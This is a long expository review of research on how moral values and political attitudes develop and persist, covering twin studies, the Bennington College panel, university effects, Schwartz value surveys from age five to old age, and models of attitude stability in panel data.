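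Zakharin and Bates (2022) found much stronger genetic influence in two studies with 2,020 participants in total. They estimated what several scales had in common, which removes much of the error in each scale. Genes accounted for 49 per cent of the differences in concern for care and fairness, and for 66 per cent of the differences in concern for loyalty, authority and purity.

Judgments of particular cases seem partly heritable too. Smith and Hatemi later used moral dilemmas instead of general statements and found consistent genetic influence (*Are moral intuitions heritable*, 2020). PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes an Australian study of two attitudes associated with utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Genes accounted for 58 per cent of the differences in how far people thought they should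 care about everyone's well-being equally, and 42 per cent of the differences in their willingness to harm some people to help others. Growing up in the same household made little difference to either attitude.

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of twin studies of values by Twito and Knafo-Noam, likewise found that the shared environment generally had a weaker influence than the other sources of difference. Parents clearly influence their children's views on some subjects, and the adoption study suggests that some of this influence lasts, but differences between families appear to explain only a small part of the moral disagreement among adults.

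Parents may matter more than a small shared-environment share suggests, because that share includes only influences that make siblings more alike. If a father's lectures about honesty convince one daughter and drive the other to rebel, he has strongly influenced both, but his influence falls under the individual environment in the calculation.

### What a whole society teaches

Twin and adoption studies, like the correlations in the Munich study, depend on differences between people, so they can't measure the effect of a lesson that everyone in a society has learned. If every family in a country taught its children that slavery is wrong and every child came to believe it, there would be no differences to attribute to genes or environment, even if the teaching was the only reason anyone held the belief.

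Schools are one way a society teaches everyone the same values. Makarova and colleagues describe them as a formal, legally sanctioned setting for passing on values such as human dignity and equality. If a new curriculum led every pupil in a country to rate equality one point higher, the estimated influence of genes and families would not change.

Heritability measured within one society doesn't explain why that society differs from another. In Bhubaneswar, where many people told Shweder's team that a widow must not eat fish, identical twins might agree more closely than fraternal twins about how wrong it is for her to do so. The judgment would then be partly heritable there, even though most of those twins would probably not make it if they had grown up in Chicago.

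## Students whose moral views changed at university

Going to university is a much milder version of an experiment researchers can't run, which is to send a random group of children from Bhubaneswar to Chicago and see which values they would keep. At about eighteen, students leave the people who taught them their first values and live among others who may not share those values. If upbringing has settled their moral views by then, they should graduate with much the same views.

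### Bennington in the 1930s

In 1934 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb took a job at Bennington College, a new and experimental women's college in rural Vermont. *Theodore Mead Newcomb* (Converse, 1994) describes its students as young women from privileged and often deeply conservative families. They arrived during the Great Depression, when many Americans wanted radical reform, and their teachers were generally not conservatives.

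Newcomb questioned the students several times about issues such as unemployment, public relief and trade unions. In 1936 he also asked which presidential candidate they and their parents preferred. The table shows support for Alf Landon, the Republican who ran against Franklin Roosevelt.

| Year of study | Students for Landon | Their parents for Landon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 66% |
| Second | 43% | 69% |
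| Third and fourth | 15% | 60% |

This compares different students on a single date, so the older ones might have been more liberal from the start. But Newcomb also followed the same women from year to year. According to seminar notes headed *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), students became more liberal as they went through college, whatever year they entered. The college as a whole also became more liberal, especially on domestic issues, so the events of the time may have contributed.

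Many students kept their parents' politics. About 60 per cent of those from conservative families stayed Republican, while 90 per cent of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The first figure probably covers students in every year, including new students who had had little time to change.

The students who changed most were those most involved in college life and most respected by their classmates. Newcomb explained this by arguing that Bennington had become their reference group, the group whose norms people use to judge themselves. A student who wanted status at the college had a reason to become more liberal, while one who still judged herself mainly by her family's norms did not. Some women may also have become liberal for other reasons and won friends because of it, since classmates felt closer to liberal students and more often had them as leaders.

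Conservative students may have been more likely to leave, which would have made those who remained look more liberal each year. Newcomb considered this but concluded that it did not explain his results. However, he was hardly a detached observer. He had joined the Socialist Party in the early thirties, and at Bennington he helped organise student political groups and a teachers' union, so some students may have given their teacher the answers they thought he wanted.

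It is also unclear how far the women's moral values changed. A student who came to support public relief had changed her judgment about what society owes the unemployed. But she and her Republican father may have cared equally about the poor and disagreed about whether the government or private charity should help them.

### Fifty years later

Newcomb returned to the same women in about 1960, when they were in their forties. Their political views had changed little since college. In the 1960 presidential election, about 60 per cent of them preferred the Democrat, John F. Kennedy, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of women of similar class, region and education. Converse reports that the converts had kept their views as firmly as the women who had arrived liberal. This is evidence against the idea that people return to their childhood values, because the converts should then have drifted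 back towards their parents' conservatism.

For a third round in 1984, the researchers planned to interview about 400 of the women by telephone and trace their views at three points over some fifty years, according to the research plan on Grantome. Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb published the results in *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan* (1991). The women, by then mostly in their sixties, favoured the Democratic candidate over Ronald Reagan by about three to one, while other college-educated women their age favoured Reagan by a similar margin.

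The women's husbands and later friends help to explain why their views lasted. Many had married men who shared their politics and had made like-minded friends, and those with conservative husbands and friends were more likely to move back to the right. Since the women chose their husbands and friends partly for their views, a change of mind at twenty could lead them to people who later helped them keep their new views.

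The political psychologist David Sears argued in 1990 that attitudes change when the pressure to change exceeds a person's resistance. Stable attitudes can therefore mean either that the person resists strongly or that they face no pressure. A Bennington graduate who spent forty years among liberals may never have had to defend her liberal views. The conservative views she grew up with might have lasted just as well if she had stayed at home and married someone local.

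In a study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, the sociologist Doug McAdam found that the company people kept played a similar role. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* follows up 212 volunteers and 118 people who had applied but did not go. The two groups' applications had been much alike. Years later, the volunteers were still more politically active, and those who kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active of all. They also earned less and had divorced more often, so their activism was more than a youthful phase. The people who stayed at home may have been less committed or more cautious in ways their applications did not show. McAdam's comparison also shows more about how people lived than about what they valued.

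### The impressionable years

Bennington became the classic example of the impressionable-years hypothesis, which holds that people are especially open to changing their social and political views from late adolescence until about their mid-twenties, and that their views then become more stable. Under this hypothesis, childhood learning could be weak even though adult attitudes are durable. The hypothesis also fits the class of 1965, whose resemblance to their parents fell most sharply between 18 and 26.

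If the hypothesis is right, a population can change its views even though most older people keep theirs. *How are an individual’s political values formed?* (2026) quotes researchers who apply the hypothesis to white voters in the American South, a Democratic stronghold that became Republican after the civil rights movement. They argue that older voters mostly kept their party while younger ones moved to the Republicans, so the region changed as the older generation died.

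Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) tested the impressionable-years hypothesis, which predicts that the stability of people's attitudes jumps after early adulthood and then stays high. It compared this with the increasing persistence hypothesis, which holds that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout life and so predicts a steady rise in stability from one age group to the next. Krosnick and Alwin compared age groups in American election panels from 1956 to 1960, 1972 to 1976 and 1980, using a statistical model that separates real change from random error in people's answers.

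The results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis and contradicted its rival. The oldest respondents gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to more random error rather than real changes of mind.

These panels followed each person for at most four years and covered politics, so they are indirect evidence about moral values over a lifetime. Visser and Krosnick later agreed that most of the evidence suggests people are very open to change in early adulthood, but warned that the methods behind it do not rule out other explanations. Their own research suggested that people become more open to change again in old age.

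Young adults may also change more because more happens to them. Within a few years, many leave home, find new friends, start work and choose a partner. If these events explain the change, a woman who emigrates at fifty might revise her views as much as a student does, and middle-aged people's views would seem firm partly because their circumstances are settled. The election panels can't test this, because few fifty-year-olds in them will have gone through anything like the move to Bennington.

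### Degrees and moral concerns

Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the “Culture War”*, looked at moral attitudes more directly. They used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which first surveyed 3,370 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in 2002–2003. The young people answered again in 2005, 2007–2008 and 2012–2013, by which time they were between 23 and 29.

In the last three waves, respondents said how far they agreed that morals are relative, with no definite rights and wrongs for everybody. They also said whether people should adjust their views of right and wrong as the world changes. In the last wave only, they completed a short version of the moral foundations questionnaire. Broćić and Miles averaged the scores for care and fairness to measure concern for others, and those for loyalty, authority and purity to measure concern for social order.

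The table gives the estimated differences, in standard deviations, between people who went to university and people who never did. A dash means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Subject and level | Concern for social order | Belief that morals are relative | Belief that morals should adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, arts and social sciences: bachelor's degree | −.34 | −.19 | +.13 |
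| The same subjects: graduate study | −.42 | −.24 | +.23 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics: bachelor's degree | −.21 | −.20 | – |
| The same subjects: graduate study | −.29 | −.24 | – |
| Business and agriculture: bachelor's degree | – | −.14 | – |
| The same subjects: graduate study | – | −.18 | +.19 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of .34 standard deviations means that the average humanities, arts or social science graduate is less concerned about social order than about 63 per cent of otherwise similar people who never enrolled. For those who went on to graduate study, the figure is about 66 per cent. These effects are moderate, but larger than that of practising a religion as a teenager. Teenagers who actively practised a religion later scored about .17 standard deviations higher on concern for order than those who did not, which is half the effect of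 a humanities, arts or social science degree and in the opposite direction.

Concern for others did not detectably differ with education. This value may therefore survive a change of surroundings, which would fit the evidence that children in very different societies condemn unprovoked harm. Most people already score high on concern for others, so the questionnaire may not have detected a rise, though it would probably have detected a fall.

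The lower belief in relativism contradicts a common complaint that universities teach students that anything goes. Students in the humanities, arts and social sciences were more likely than people without higher education to think that morals should adapt to a changing world, and also more likely to think that some things are definitely right or wrong. These views are compatible, since someone may believe that discrimination was always wrong and that society's moral rules therefore had to change.

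### Did university cause the difference?

Young people who already care little about authority may be more likely to study sociology, in which case a difference that existed beforehand would be mistaken for an effect of the degree. Broćić and Miles had to deal with this problem differently for relativism than for moral concerns.

Participants answered the questions on relativism three times, so the researchers could compare each person's answers before and after a change in education. Anything about a person that stays the same, such as family background, cannot distort this comparison. But the comparison ignores differences between people, which makes its estimates imprecise. The researchers therefore tested whether including those differences changed the results. They found no statistically reliable difference and reported the more precise estimates, shown in the table.

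When the researchers compared people only with themselves, those who took up the humanities, arts or social sciences became clearly less relativist, with a coefficient of −.21. The coefficient for science and technology students was +.06, too imprecise to show a change in either direction. The reported fall in relativism among science and technology students therefore depends mostly on comparing them with other people, and selection could still explain it.

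Participants completed the questionnaire on moral concerns only once, so the researchers could not measure how those concerns had changed. Instead, they used data from the first wave, before anyone had started university, to adjust for parents' income, education and politics, and for the teenagers' religion, school grades, personality and educational hopes. They also adjusted for answers to early questions related to the moral concerns that had not yet been measured, such as how much the teenagers cared about marginalised people and what they thought of sex before marriage. This analysis covered the 2,012 participants who answered in the last wave.

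If a sixteen-year-old's respect for authority affects her choice of subject in ways that these questions missed, the estimates for social order are still wrong. Broćić and Miles accept that their causal claim is weaker here than for relativism. Even if university did cause the gap, a single measurement can't show whose views changed. Graduates may have come to care less about authority and loyalty, or people who went straight into work may have come to care more while graduates' views stayed the same.

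Among students from politically moderate homes, a degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences was associated with .58 standard deviations less concern for order. Among students with conservative parents, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Perhaps a conservative upbringing partly protects students' values, or there were too few such students to detect an effect. These results make it unlikely that the overall finding comes only from liberal families sending liberal children to liberal departments.

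Researchers have two main explanations for why university might change moral views. The first is that higher education trains people to think abstractly and take other perspectives, which should make students in every subject more tolerant and more sceptical of tradition. The second is that students learn the norms of their subject and its teachers. The differences between subjects support the second explanation. So does the fall in relativism, since greater awareness of other perspectives might be expected to make people less certain. But relativism was also lower among business graduates, and business schools teach little moral theory. Broćić and Miles suggest that joining the educated professions may itself make people more confident in their moral views.

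They also estimate that higher education moves about 63 per cent of students in a liberal direction on at least one of the measures. This figure counts everyone whose subject and level of study were associated with a liberal shift on average, so it includes some students who will have moved the other way or not at all.

### Friends and rules at Harvard

Unlike the American youth study, the study by Bollich and colleagues used the same moral questions at the beginning and end of university. The data came from Harvard in the 1960s, when the college admitted only men. Students considered sixteen conflicts between loyalty to a friend and the rules of society. For example, they imagined being a theatre critic deciding whether to praise a friend's bad play, or an exam supervisor deciding whether to report a friend caught cheating. They said how strongly they felt obliged to help the friend and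 then whether they would do it.

The correlation between the first and final years was .52 for the sense of obligation and .53 for the decision. The statistical model had removed much of the random error, so most of the change in students' positions relative to one another was probably real. Two personality traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, were more stable, with correlations of about .70.

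On average, the students came to feel more obliged to their friends and more willing to break a rule for them. Someone might have predicted the opposite if they expected young adults to progress from Kohlberg's third stage, which emphasizes loyalty to people close to them, to his fourth, which emphasizes social order. The result doesn't refute Kohlberg, because he scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts. It is closer to what Murphy and Gilligan saw in former students who had begun to give more weight to circumstances and the people involved.

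Becoming more responsible doesn't seem to explain the shift in students' answers. Conscientious students were less inclined to bend the rules for a friend, and the group became more conscientious over the four years, which should have made their answers favour the rules more. Bollich and colleagues found little sign that changes in personality were correlated with changes in moral decisions.

Harvard may have changed the students, since they lived closely with friends there and might have been asked for such favours. But the researchers had no comparison group of young men who went straight to work, and they followed students at only one college during one decade. The same shift might have happened to anyone between 18 and 22, or to Americans of all ages as trust in institutions began to weaken in the 1960s.

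## Value rankings from age five to old age

The university studies cover only a few years of early adulthood, and most deal with politics or particular dilemmas. Researchers who use Schwartz's ten values have asked people of almost every age which general goals matter most to them. No single study runs from childhood to old age, but together these studies show when people's values change most and in which direction.

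### How young children rank values

*Value Development from Middle Childhood to Early Adulthood* (Döring, Daniel and Knafo-Noam, 2016), an overview of research on children's values, begins with a father telling his six-and-a-half-year-old daughter that love is the most important thing. She corrects him, saying that having fun comes first, followed by love, happiness and care. According to the review *The Development of Values in Middle Childhood*, children have a meaningful understanding of values by age five. Many children can't yet read a questionnaire at that age, so researchers use pictures and short films.

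The Picture-Based Value Survey for Children has 20 pictures, two for each of Schwartz's values. Each picture shows a character who could be a boy or a girl doing something that expresses the value. The child receives the pictures as stickers and sorts them into five levels, from "very important" to "not at all important", but can't put them all at the top.

The Animated Values Instrument, designed for children as young as five, shows 21 short clips in 21 sets of five. In each set, the child picks the clip most like her and the clip least like her. Every clip appears five times, and appears with every other clip exactly once. A clip's score is the number of times she picked it as most like her minus the number of times she picked it as least like her, divided by five, so scores range from −1 to 1.

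Children's value rankings are far from random. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries. They mapped how the values in each sample related to one another and checked whether any value fell among its opposites in Schwartz's circle. Only one of 130 possible cases did. It came from a sample of young Swiss children, whose answers placed independence among order and tradition.

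But the pictures show particular acts, and a child may rank a picture highly just because she enjoys doing what it shows. Döring and her co-authors suggest that young children hold a more concrete precursor of adult values, which becomes more abstract as they grow. So if a seven-year-old's ranking changes, she may have come to care about something else, or she may now understand the pictures differently.

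### The first years of school

Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, followed nearly 1,300 Swiss children in 96 classes, who were just under seven on average at the start. The children sorted the stickers four times within a year and a half. Power and achievement fell in importance by about 0.6 standard deviations, while benevolence and universalism rose by about 0.3.

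Other studies mostly found a similar shift. Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky (*Middle childhood development in personal values*, 2024) questioned 298 children every year for four years, starting at about age seven. Concern for others and openness to change became more important to the children, while self-enhancement and conservation became less important. Daniel, Benish-Weisman and colleagues (*Value Profiles During Middle Childhood*) found that Australian children aged five to twelve either kept the same pattern of values over two years or moved to one that focused on other people.

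Polish children seem to have changed in the opposite direction. Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016), in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, measured the children's values three times at yearly intervals. According to Döring and colleagues' summary of the results, self-transcendence became less important in middle childhood and self-enhancement became more important. Growing concern for others may therefore be common at this age, but it isn't universal.

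Children also begin to keep their positions relative to one another. In the Polish study, values became more stable between the ages of seven and eleven. Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky likewise found that rank-order stability rose with age, but it was lower over longer intervals.

In the Swiss study, teachers rated how supportive, competitive, disciplined and eager to learn each child was. Children who valued helping others more than their classmates did were slightly more supportive at the next survey, and more supportive children later gave more weight to helping others. All four kinds of behaviour predicted later values, and values predicted three of the four kinds of later behaviour. The exception was the effect of conservation values on discipline, but this means little because the estimated effect was about as large as the others and just missed the threshold for significance.

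Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues suggest that children may learn what they value by observing their own behavior. A girl whose teacher often asks her to help may conclude that helping matters to her. Some of a seven-year-old's values would then come from habits that adults have encouraged. However, the effects of behavior on values and of values on behavior were both small.

### Values that don't fit together

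Daniel, Bardi and colleagues tested whether children with unusual combinations of values later change their values more than other children do. Power and achievement are next to each other in Schwartz's circle of values, so a boy who ranks being in charge first and doing well last has an unusual combination. So does a girl who gives equal importance to obeying rules and deciding for herself.

The researchers measured how far each child's first ranking departed from Schwartz's circle and from the typical arrangement in the child's own sample. The correlations between these departures and how much the child's values changed averaged .15 to .20 for Schwartz's circle and .29 to .40 for the sample's typical arrangement. They were similar in young children and teenagers.

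One explanation is that children feel tension when their goals conflict, and they resolve it by changing their priorities. If so, some of the change in childhood reduces conflict among their values, and the new values may last longer than the ones they replace.

A simpler explanation is careless or confused answering. A child who places stickers at random will produce a strange ranking the first time and a different one the next, even if her values haven't changed. This could account for part of the result, because the correlations were lower when the researchers used trends over three or more surveys instead of the difference between two, and one careless answer distorts a trend less. According to *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, children's values fitted together best at nine and ten, rather than becoming steadily more coherent with age.

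### Adolescence

Power gains importance again in adolescence. *Value development during adolescence* (2019) reports on 520 Jewish and Arab Israelis who ranked their values every year for four years, starting at nearly 14. Power became more important to both groups and tradition less important. Self-direction gained importance only among the Jewish teenagers. Benevolence, conformity and security were more likely to lose importance than to gain it. Over the same years, the participants' positions relative to one another became more stable.

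Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, found a similar pattern in 465 high-school students aged 15 to 18. Benevolence became less important and the desire to dominate others became more important, but so did concern for nature. These are changes in relative importance, so the students may not have cared any less about their friends.

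In the same study, a student's ranking at one time correlated .66, on average, with the same student's ranking at another. But most people put benevolence above power, so even two strangers' rankings tend to be alike. When the researchers removed what the students had in common, the average correlation fell to .45. About a third of the apparent stability therefore came from priorities that nearly everyone shared.

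Döring and colleagues report that people across the world tend to rank benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. They add that the few studies of children and adolescents confirm this.

### How well adults keep their places

The longest records for adults come from panel studies in Germany and the Netherlands. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*. In one, 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers rated ten values every three and a half years from about age 28 to 46. The other was a large sample of the general population, followed from about age 21 to 45.

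Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues surveyed 864 adults in the United States up to four times at yearly intervals for *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (2019), to study how far people put their own interests ahead of a wider community's concerns. The table also includes the 12-year Dutch panel described earlier, 270 young Italians from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, and the pupils from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (2020), both by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues.

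| Group | Ages | Years between measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in early adolescence | 10 to 12 | 2 | .39 to .77, corrected for error |
| High-school students | 15 to 18 | 3 | .30 to .56 |
| Young Italians | 20 to 28 | 4 | average .69, then .77 |
| German general population | 21 to 46 | 2 to 9 | .32 to .72 |
| German peace activists | 28 to 46 | 3½ | .48 to .69 |
| American adults | 18 to 63 at the start | 3 | .54 to .75 |
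| Dutch people born 1980–1992 | 16 to 28 at the start | 12 | average .34 |
| Dutch people born 1965–1979 | 29 to 43 at the start | 12 | average .43 |
| Dutch people born 1946–1964 | 44 to 62 at the start | 12 | average .47 |
| Dutch people born 1925–1945 | 63 to 83 at the start | 12 | average .40 |

The questionnaires and intervals differ too much for an exact comparison between studies. Within the Dutch panel, the rankings of people who were in their teens and twenties at the start changed the most. Beyond those ages, stability doesn't clearly keep rising. Among the peace activists, rankings on openness to change became more stable with age, but rankings on conservation became less stable, with the correlation falling from .69 to .54. Each figure is based on fewer than 200 people, so chance could explain much of this.

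The general population sample is larger and allows a fairer comparison, because two of its intervals were four years long. Between the ages of about 35 and 39, the correlations for the four groups of values ran from .49 to .68. Between 42 and 46, all four were higher, by .04 to .09. But the panel recruited new members in between, so the two sets of correlations come from partly different people. Thalmayer and colleagues found some differences in stability between age groups, but for most of their scales, stability did not rise with each decade of life.

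The Dutch figures also show that values can be fairly stable even when the correlations between surveys are modest. The average correlation between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, was about .53. If these correlations fell short of 1 because of lasting changes that built on one another, the correlation after twelve years would be about .02, the product of the six correlations. It was actually .44, so most of the movement between surveys must have been random error or short-lived fluctuation.

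The first two surveys, taken a year apart, give an estimate of this noise. Dividing the 12-year correlation of .44 by the one-year correlation of .53 gives a corrected correlation of .83. If scores follow a bell curve, about 81 per cent of the people in the upper half would still be there twelve years later. For benevolence, the same calculation gives .79, well above the earlier estimate of .58, which corrected for the scale's unreliability but not for passing moods. Both corrected figures are somewhat too high, because they treat any real change during the first year as noise.

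Leijen and colleagues also included only the 24 per cent of the original respondents who had answered every survey. People who reliably fill in questionnaires for twelve years may lead more settled lives than those who drop out.

### Which values rise and fall in adulthood

Over 18 years, the German peace activists came to care slightly more about others (self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 standard deviations) and slightly less about their own success (self-enhancement fell by about 0.15). The Swiss schoolchildren's self-enhancement had fallen four times as far within a year and a half. The activists' largest change was in conservation, which rose by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered.

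The general population changed more than the activists. Between about 21 and 45, people without a university education lowered their ratings of self-enhancement and openness by roughly 0.7 standard deviations each. Their conservation score rose by about as much, but it was based on how important they considered having children and a happy relationship. They may have come to want a family without becoming more attached to order or tradition. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so their smaller rise is better evidence that those values changed.

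Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, noting that about 45 per cent of the variation in the activists' answers came from individuals answering differently at different times. But steady individual trends accounted for only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation. The rest could be real changes that later reversed, or noise.

In the Dutch panel, values changed most in the youngest generation. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security became more important to them, while stimulation and power became less so. The two middle generations changed less, though mostly in the same direction, and the oldest hardly changed. The importance of achievement and conformity did not change in any generation.

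Thalmayer's team also found slow change in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the pursuit of self-interest fell by an average of 0.26 points a year. At that rate, a typical person would need about 52 years to move by one standard deviation. The estimate also draws on comparisons between younger and older participants, so generational differences may have influenced it.

All of these studies come from wealthy Western countries. Dobewall, Tormos and Vauclair (2017), in *Normative value change across the human life cycle*, used European Social Survey data from 26 countries. The survey questions new people each time, so they compared samples of the same generation between 2002 and 2015 instead of following individuals. Most generations came to value self-transcendence more between late adolescence and young adulthood. From middle adulthood on, age made almost no difference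 in Eastern Europe and little in Southern Europe. The shift towards self-transcendence was also stronger in richer countries. Events that affected everyone during those 13 years could have contributed, because the researchers did not try to separate their effects from those of ageing.

In most of the adult studies, then, people came to care a little more about others as they aged. Together with the studies of children, this suggests that concern for others often becomes more important in the first years of school, less important in adolescence and more important again in adulthood. Someone whose answers followed this pattern could hold much the same values at ten and at forty but quite different ones at sixteen.

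### What life events do

People whose lives have been disrupted may change their values more than the slow average trends suggest. Döring and colleagues describe studies in which adults and adolescents, after war and terrorist attacks, placed more importance on values concerned with protection against threat and less on those concerned with growth and freedom. People who move to a more individualistic country tend to give more weight to openness.

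Daniel, Bardi and colleagues note that changes in values can be short-lived and reversible. Even an adventurous film can make teenagers rate excitement as more important, at least for a while. To show that a war has permanently changed someone's values, a researcher would have to question that person again years later, and ideally would know what they valued before the war.

People also choose many of the events that seem to change them. Anat Bardi and colleagues questioned English police trainees before their training and nine months later. According to Smallenbroek and colleagues, the trainees' results suggest that people who already hold a value strongly are more likely to develop it further. Much of the difference between police officers and other people could therefore exist before they join. The same could be true of students who choose to study sociology.

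Parenthood is another possible cause. Leijen and colleagues suggest it helps explain why the youngest Dutch generation changed most, since having children may lead people to promote concern for others. But their analysis didn't include whether people had become parents. The same years also bring first jobs, new homes and lasting relationships, any of which could have a similar effect.

### Moral foundations and politics

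Researchers have used moral foundations mainly to explain political disagreement. On one common reading of the theory, people's moral intuitions lead them to the political left or right. If so, a person's foundations should be fairly stable, and when they change, the person's politics should follow. In the research that cast doubt on the heritability of moral foundations, Smith, Hatemi and colleagues also questioned people more than once. They found that individuals' scores varied substantially over time and that these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes.

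In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) used two panel studies and a national survey to test whether political ideology shapes moral foundations or the reverse. In the panels, people's ideology at the first survey predicted their moral foundations at the second better than their foundations predicted their later ideology, after accounting for where they started on each. This suggests that a woman who moves to the right at forty may come to see loyalty and authority as more important because of her new politics.

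Both findings are less certain because the original questionnaire measured some foundations so unreliably. Measurement error also makes a variable look like a weaker predictor than it is. If a single question about ideology is more reliable than a short loyalty scale, ideology will tend to look like the stronger cause even when the two influence each other equally. The results still count against treating these scores as a fixed moral core that people acquire in childhood and later express in their politics.

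With the revised questionnaire, Zakharin and Bates found that older people valued loyalty, authority and purity more than younger people did. The association with age was strongest for loyalty, at .28 in the United States and .18 in Britain. Older people were slightly less concerned about equality, and concern for care did not differ by age.

Since each participant answered only once, these differences could come from upbringing as well as from ageing. The strength of the association also varies between countries. For purity, it was .21 in the United States, .07 in Britain and .29 in an earlier New Zealand study. Ageing alone would produce such different figures only if people aged differently in each country, though differences between samples and questionnaires could also contribute.

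Even the level result for care across age groups doesn't prove that care is stable as people age. If people came to value care more as they aged, but each generation also started out valuing it more than the last, the two trends could cancel out in a single survey.

Panel studies of the Schwartz values closest to authority give mixed evidence on whether authority becomes more important to people as they age. In the Netherlands, being polite and obedient did not become more important to any generation over twelve years, but order, politeness and tradition did become more important to the German peace activists. Ageing might therefore explain part of the difference Zakharin and Bates found, but there is little reason to think it explains all of it.

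### From primary school to midlife

None of the studies of Schwartz values described here follows the same people from primary school to midlife. For their project, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues invited every researcher they knew of who had published repeated measurements of young people's values. All the data they combined date from 2011 to 2022, so a child who was eleven at the start would have been at most 22 by the end.

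The main obstacle is that researchers long had no suitable way to measure young children's values. The picture survey dates only from 2010, and a child who completed it at seven that year will not turn forty until 2043. An older project may have asked schoolchildren about their values in another way and surveyed the same people again in middle age, but its results would be hard to compare with these.

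Joining the shorter studies can't fill the gap, because multiplying the correlations from successive stages of life could greatly underestimate how stable people's values are, as it would have in the Dutch panel. The German general population study comes closest to covering the missing years. Its youngest members were 14 in 1990, and some people who answered that year were still taking part in 2016. But Smallenbroek and colleagues report correlations only between consecutive surveys, so their results don't show how well someone's values at 14 predict their values at 40.

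## Adults asked the same questions for years: the dispute over lasting change

In the Dutch panel, most of the movement in people's value rankings between one survey and the next was noise or soon reversed. Sociologists have argued since 2020 about whether the same is true of adults' opinions more broadly, including those on abortion, adultery and lying. If it is, societies change their moral views mainly as younger generations replace older ones, and most people keep the views they held when they entered adulthood. If it isn't, small lasting changes could add up over fifty years and leave someone with very different views from the ones she held at twenty.

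### Two explanations of a changed answer

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether mothers with jobs can be as close to their children as mothers who stay at home. Suppose a man says no in 2006 and yes in 2008. He may have changed his mind, perhaps because his daughter went back to work after having a baby. Or he may have seen a touching film the night before the second interview, in which case he will probably say no again in 2010.

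Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote each possibility as an equation. The first is the active updating model:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a person's answer at time $t$, and $v_t$ is the effect of anything new since the last interview. Each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else changes it. Earlier answers don't help predict the next one, because the latest answer already includes their influence.

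The second is the settled dispositions model:

$$y_t = U + v_t$$

$U$ is a baseline that the person brought to the first interview. New experiences can push an answer away from it, but the baseline does not change, and later answers tend to return to it.

Many theories about society depend on one model or the other. If adults adopt the opinions of their friends, or come to agree with the party they vote for, they must be updating their views. If public opinion changes mainly because older generations die, most adults must have settled dispositions.

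A settled disposition isn't necessarily a firm conviction. Someone who has never thought about a question and answers almost at random each time also fits the second model, because his answers vary around a fixed average.

### Predicting the third answer

Both models allow a person's answers to change between two interviews, so it takes a third to show which model is right. Suppose a woman answers 2 on a five-point scale in her first interview and 4 in her second, two years later. If she has updated her view, the best guess for her third answer is 4. If her answers vary around a fixed baseline, the first two are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess is their average, 3.

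Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one formula:

$$\text{expected third answer} = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1]$$

The weight φ (phi) measures how much more the second answer matters than the first. If φ is 1, only the second counts, as in the active updating model. If φ is .5, both count equally, as in the settled dispositions model. β (beta) measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. If everyone answered at random, β would be 0 and the best guess for anyone would be the group's average, which would equal α. If α is 0, β is 1 and φ is .62, the predicted next answer for the woman who said 2 and then 4 is .62 × 4 + .38 × 2, or 3.24.

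Between 2006 and 2014, the General Social Survey interviewed three groups of adults three times each, with about two years between interviews. Kiley and Vaisey applied the formula to 183 questions and scales. For 75 of them, about 40 per cent, they found no evidence of updating. Most values of φ fell between .5 and .6, so an answer given two years earlier predicted the latest answer only slightly better than one given four years earlier.

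One question was whether a woman pregnant after a rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. Because the question allows only yes or no, each third answer had to match the first or the second. If nobody's baseline had moved, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated their second answer, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

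That figure is probably only about half the true number. If some of the 257 really changed their minds, only the others would have split evenly. For 147 people to have kept the new answer, about 37 must have changed for good, and half of the remaining 220 must have kept it by chance. But 37 people are only 1.6 per cent of the sample. The question also had a higher φ than three quarters of the others.

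Lasting change was especially rare in views on gender, race and civil liberties. On some questions about race, answers were so erratic that neither model described them well. Lasting change was more common in public behavior, such as attending church. Someone who joins a church makes friends who expect him to keep coming, while nobody may notice if he changes his mind about divorce. Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change on some moral questions, including premarital sex, abortion for women in poverty, and whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves. Views on gay rights were the most striking exception to the general stability.

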